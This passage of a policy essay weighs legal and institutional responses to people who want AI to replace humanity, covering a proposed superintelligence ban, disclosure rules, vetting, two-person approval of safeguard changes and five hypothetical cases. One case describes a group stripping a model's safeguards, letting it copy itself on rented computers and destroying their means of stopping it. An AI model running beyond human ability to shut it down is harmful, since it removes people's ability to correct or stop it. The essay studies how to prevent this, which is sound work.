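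Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, as it does for nuclear power stations. A regulator can refuse permission before anything goes wrong, and can take a licence away. But small companies may not be able to afford the process, and the regulator may depend on advice from the industry it is supposed to restrain. Audits are cheaper and can continue after a system's release. Auditors can miss what a company hides, though, and they have a reason to be lenient if the company pays them, as Enron paid Arthur Andersen.

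The most far-reaching option is a ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's 2026 bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy it, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would create a new government department for AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

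An effective ban on superintelligence would prevent an unwanted successor no matter who hoped to build one, but much depends on what the ban covers. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This standard is much lower than one requiring AI to far exceed the best humans at nearly everything. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

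That objection is strong against the bill's broad definition, but weaker against the part that covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Such AI is close to what people fear, though testing for this capability safely would be hard. A ban in one country might also send the work to another, so the bill would require the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

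### Rules that look at motive

Rules that apply regardless of motive cannot cover every decision. Somebody has to choose what the safety tests measure and how much risk is acceptable, and the public has an interest in knowing what that person is trying to achieve.

Lawmakers could require officials and advisers to disclose whether they want machines to inherit the world. Governments already ask many of them about shares and outside jobs, because a financial interest can bias advice. Wanting machines to inherit the world could bias advice on AI at least as much. But disclosure could become a loyalty test. Dishonest advisers would keep quiet, and honest ones might lose their jobs over a philosophical opinion.

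Article VI of the U.S. Constitution forbids any religious test for public office. If successionism is religious enough for Title VII to protect, the government may also be unable to require officeholders to reject it. No court has had to decide this.

Lawmakers could adopt a narrow rule requiring advisers to disclose their published statements, their paid and unpaid positions, and the purpose of each policy they recommend. A legislator could then ask, "Is this policy meant to ensure that people can shut down AI systems?" without asking anyone what they think about consciousness.

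Company charters are another way to put aims on record. Many American states allow *public benefit corporations*, which must pursue a stated benefit as well as profit. A company could promise in its charter to keep its AI under human control, and a director who wanted to break the promise would have to change the charter or defy it. But charters tend to be vague, and the public usually cannot enforce them. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders can sue over the stated benefit, and they generally need to own about 2 percent of the shares. Delaware law lets the benefit go to "entities" or "interests" as well as people, and nobody has tested whether those terms could cover an AI.

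The most intrusive option is to vet people for sensitive posts, such as those that control a model's safeguards. One person in such a post might do enormous damage, and governments already vet people who handle nuclear weapons. But vetting for a rare belief mostly catches the wrong people. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 1,000 employees are successionists. If interviews identified half of them but also wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else, the lab would flag 10 successionists and 49 other people. If only one successionist in a hundred would commit sabotage, the lab would flag about 590 people for every saboteur it found.

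Requiring two people to approve every change to a safeguard would protect a lab better. If the lab chose each pair at random, the chance that both were successionists would be about 1 in 2,600, though the rule would work less well if employees could choose their own partners. It would also catch careless engineers, spies and people taking bribes.

In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred all members of certain communist organisations from working at defence plants. The law did not distinguish between active and passive members, or between sensitive and ordinary jobs. A rule against employing successionists anywhere in the AI industry would have the same faults. Vetting is easier to defend if it covers only a few posts and focuses on conduct, such as bypassing security controls or helping others to do so.

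Lawmakers and employers should therefore rely mainly on rules that apply regardless of motive. Questions about motive are most useful for the few people whose judgement rules cannot replace, and even then the questions should be about what someone intends to do with the job.

### Five cases

Suppose an engineer at an AI company publishes an essay arguing that a conscious AI would deserve to replace us. This is advocacy, and people who disagree should answer it. If she works on billing software, her employer has no reason to do anything. If she builds shutdown mechanisms, her manager can reasonably ask whether she will build them to work, and have a colleague test them, as a careful company would with anyone's work. If she deliberately leaves a fault in one, the company can dismiss her for that without mentioning the essay.

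Suppose a chief executive posts that his company's job is to build humanity's heir and then get out of the way. The government could not punish him for this, but he has far more power than an engineer, so he owes people an explanation. His board should ask whether he would release a system that nobody could shut down, and should record his answer. If the directors object to the answer, they can replace him. Legislators can invite him to testify. One post is weak evidence of what someone wants, as Elon Musk's changing statements show, so it also helps to check whether the company's safety work has changed. If he has promised investors that the company's AI will stay under human control while ordering his staff to make that impossible, he may have committed fraud.

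Suppose an adviser is helping a government write rules on when companies must be able to switch their AI off. She has no shares in any AI company, but she has told friends that machines deserve the future and that she hopes the rules will be weak. Although her belief about machines is private, her hope for the rules is a public matter because it concerns the job the public pays her to do. The minister should ask every adviser to explain in writing what their recommendations would achieve, and publish the answers with the advice. If she says she wants strong rules while working to weaken them, the minister can remove her for deceiving the government. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to federal officials about something material can also be a crime.

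A company could state in its charter that its purpose is to create a conscious AI that will inherit the Earth, which would leave no doubt about its motive. That purpose is probably legal today, since companies may generally pursue any lawful aim, but it would not be if Congress banned superintelligence. Until then, regulators should apply the same tests to the company as to its rivals, but give less weight to any promise that depends on its goodwill. Customers, investors and governments can refuse to deal with it. Refusing to register the company would be a mistake, because later founders with the same aim would hide it by writing that their purpose was to advance science.

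Suppose a dozen people obtain a powerful AI model, remove its safeguards and rent computers on which it can run and copy itself. They plan to start it and then destroy their own means of stopping it. Chin and colleagues describe staying in control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and this group intends to prevent anyone from intervening. The authorities should stop the group at once because it has gone beyond advocacy.

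If members of such a group stole an AI model or rented computers under false names, prosecutors could charge them with theft or fraud. If they agreed to kill people, they could be charged with conspiracy to murder even if nobody died. Their essays could also be evidence, because the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that prosecutors may use what people have said to prove motive or intent.

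But a group might have acquired the model legally and sincerely expect it to be kind to everyone. American federal law does not appear to have a specific offence of releasing an AI that nobody can control, so prosecutors might struggle to find a crime before the harm happened. This gap is the best argument for a law that ignores motive. Such a law could forbid anyone to release a system above a certain level of capability without a reliable way to stop it. It would need that threshold because people regularly publish small models that they can never recall, and most of those do little harm.

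### What to ask about a reported successionist

A reader who comes across a claim that somebody wants AI to replace humanity can ask four questions:

1. **Which claim did the person make?** Expecting succession, accepting it and wanting it are different positions.
2. **In whose words?** A full statement from the person is better evidence than a headline, a rival's accusation or a memory of a party.
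3. **With what power?** A novelist, a junior engineer and the head of an AI lab can do very different amounts with the same belief.
4. **What act?** The person may have weakened a safeguard, misled a regulator or done nothing at all.

A researcher in New York told Sigal Samuel that he could accept human extinction, though he did not say he wanted it. Samuel quoted a few of his words and paraphrased the rest. He worked for a major AI company, but Samuel did not name him, say what authority he had, or report any dangerous act. Her account would not justify finding out who he is or getting him dismissed, but it would be reasonable to ask his company who can change its safeguards and who checks those people's work.
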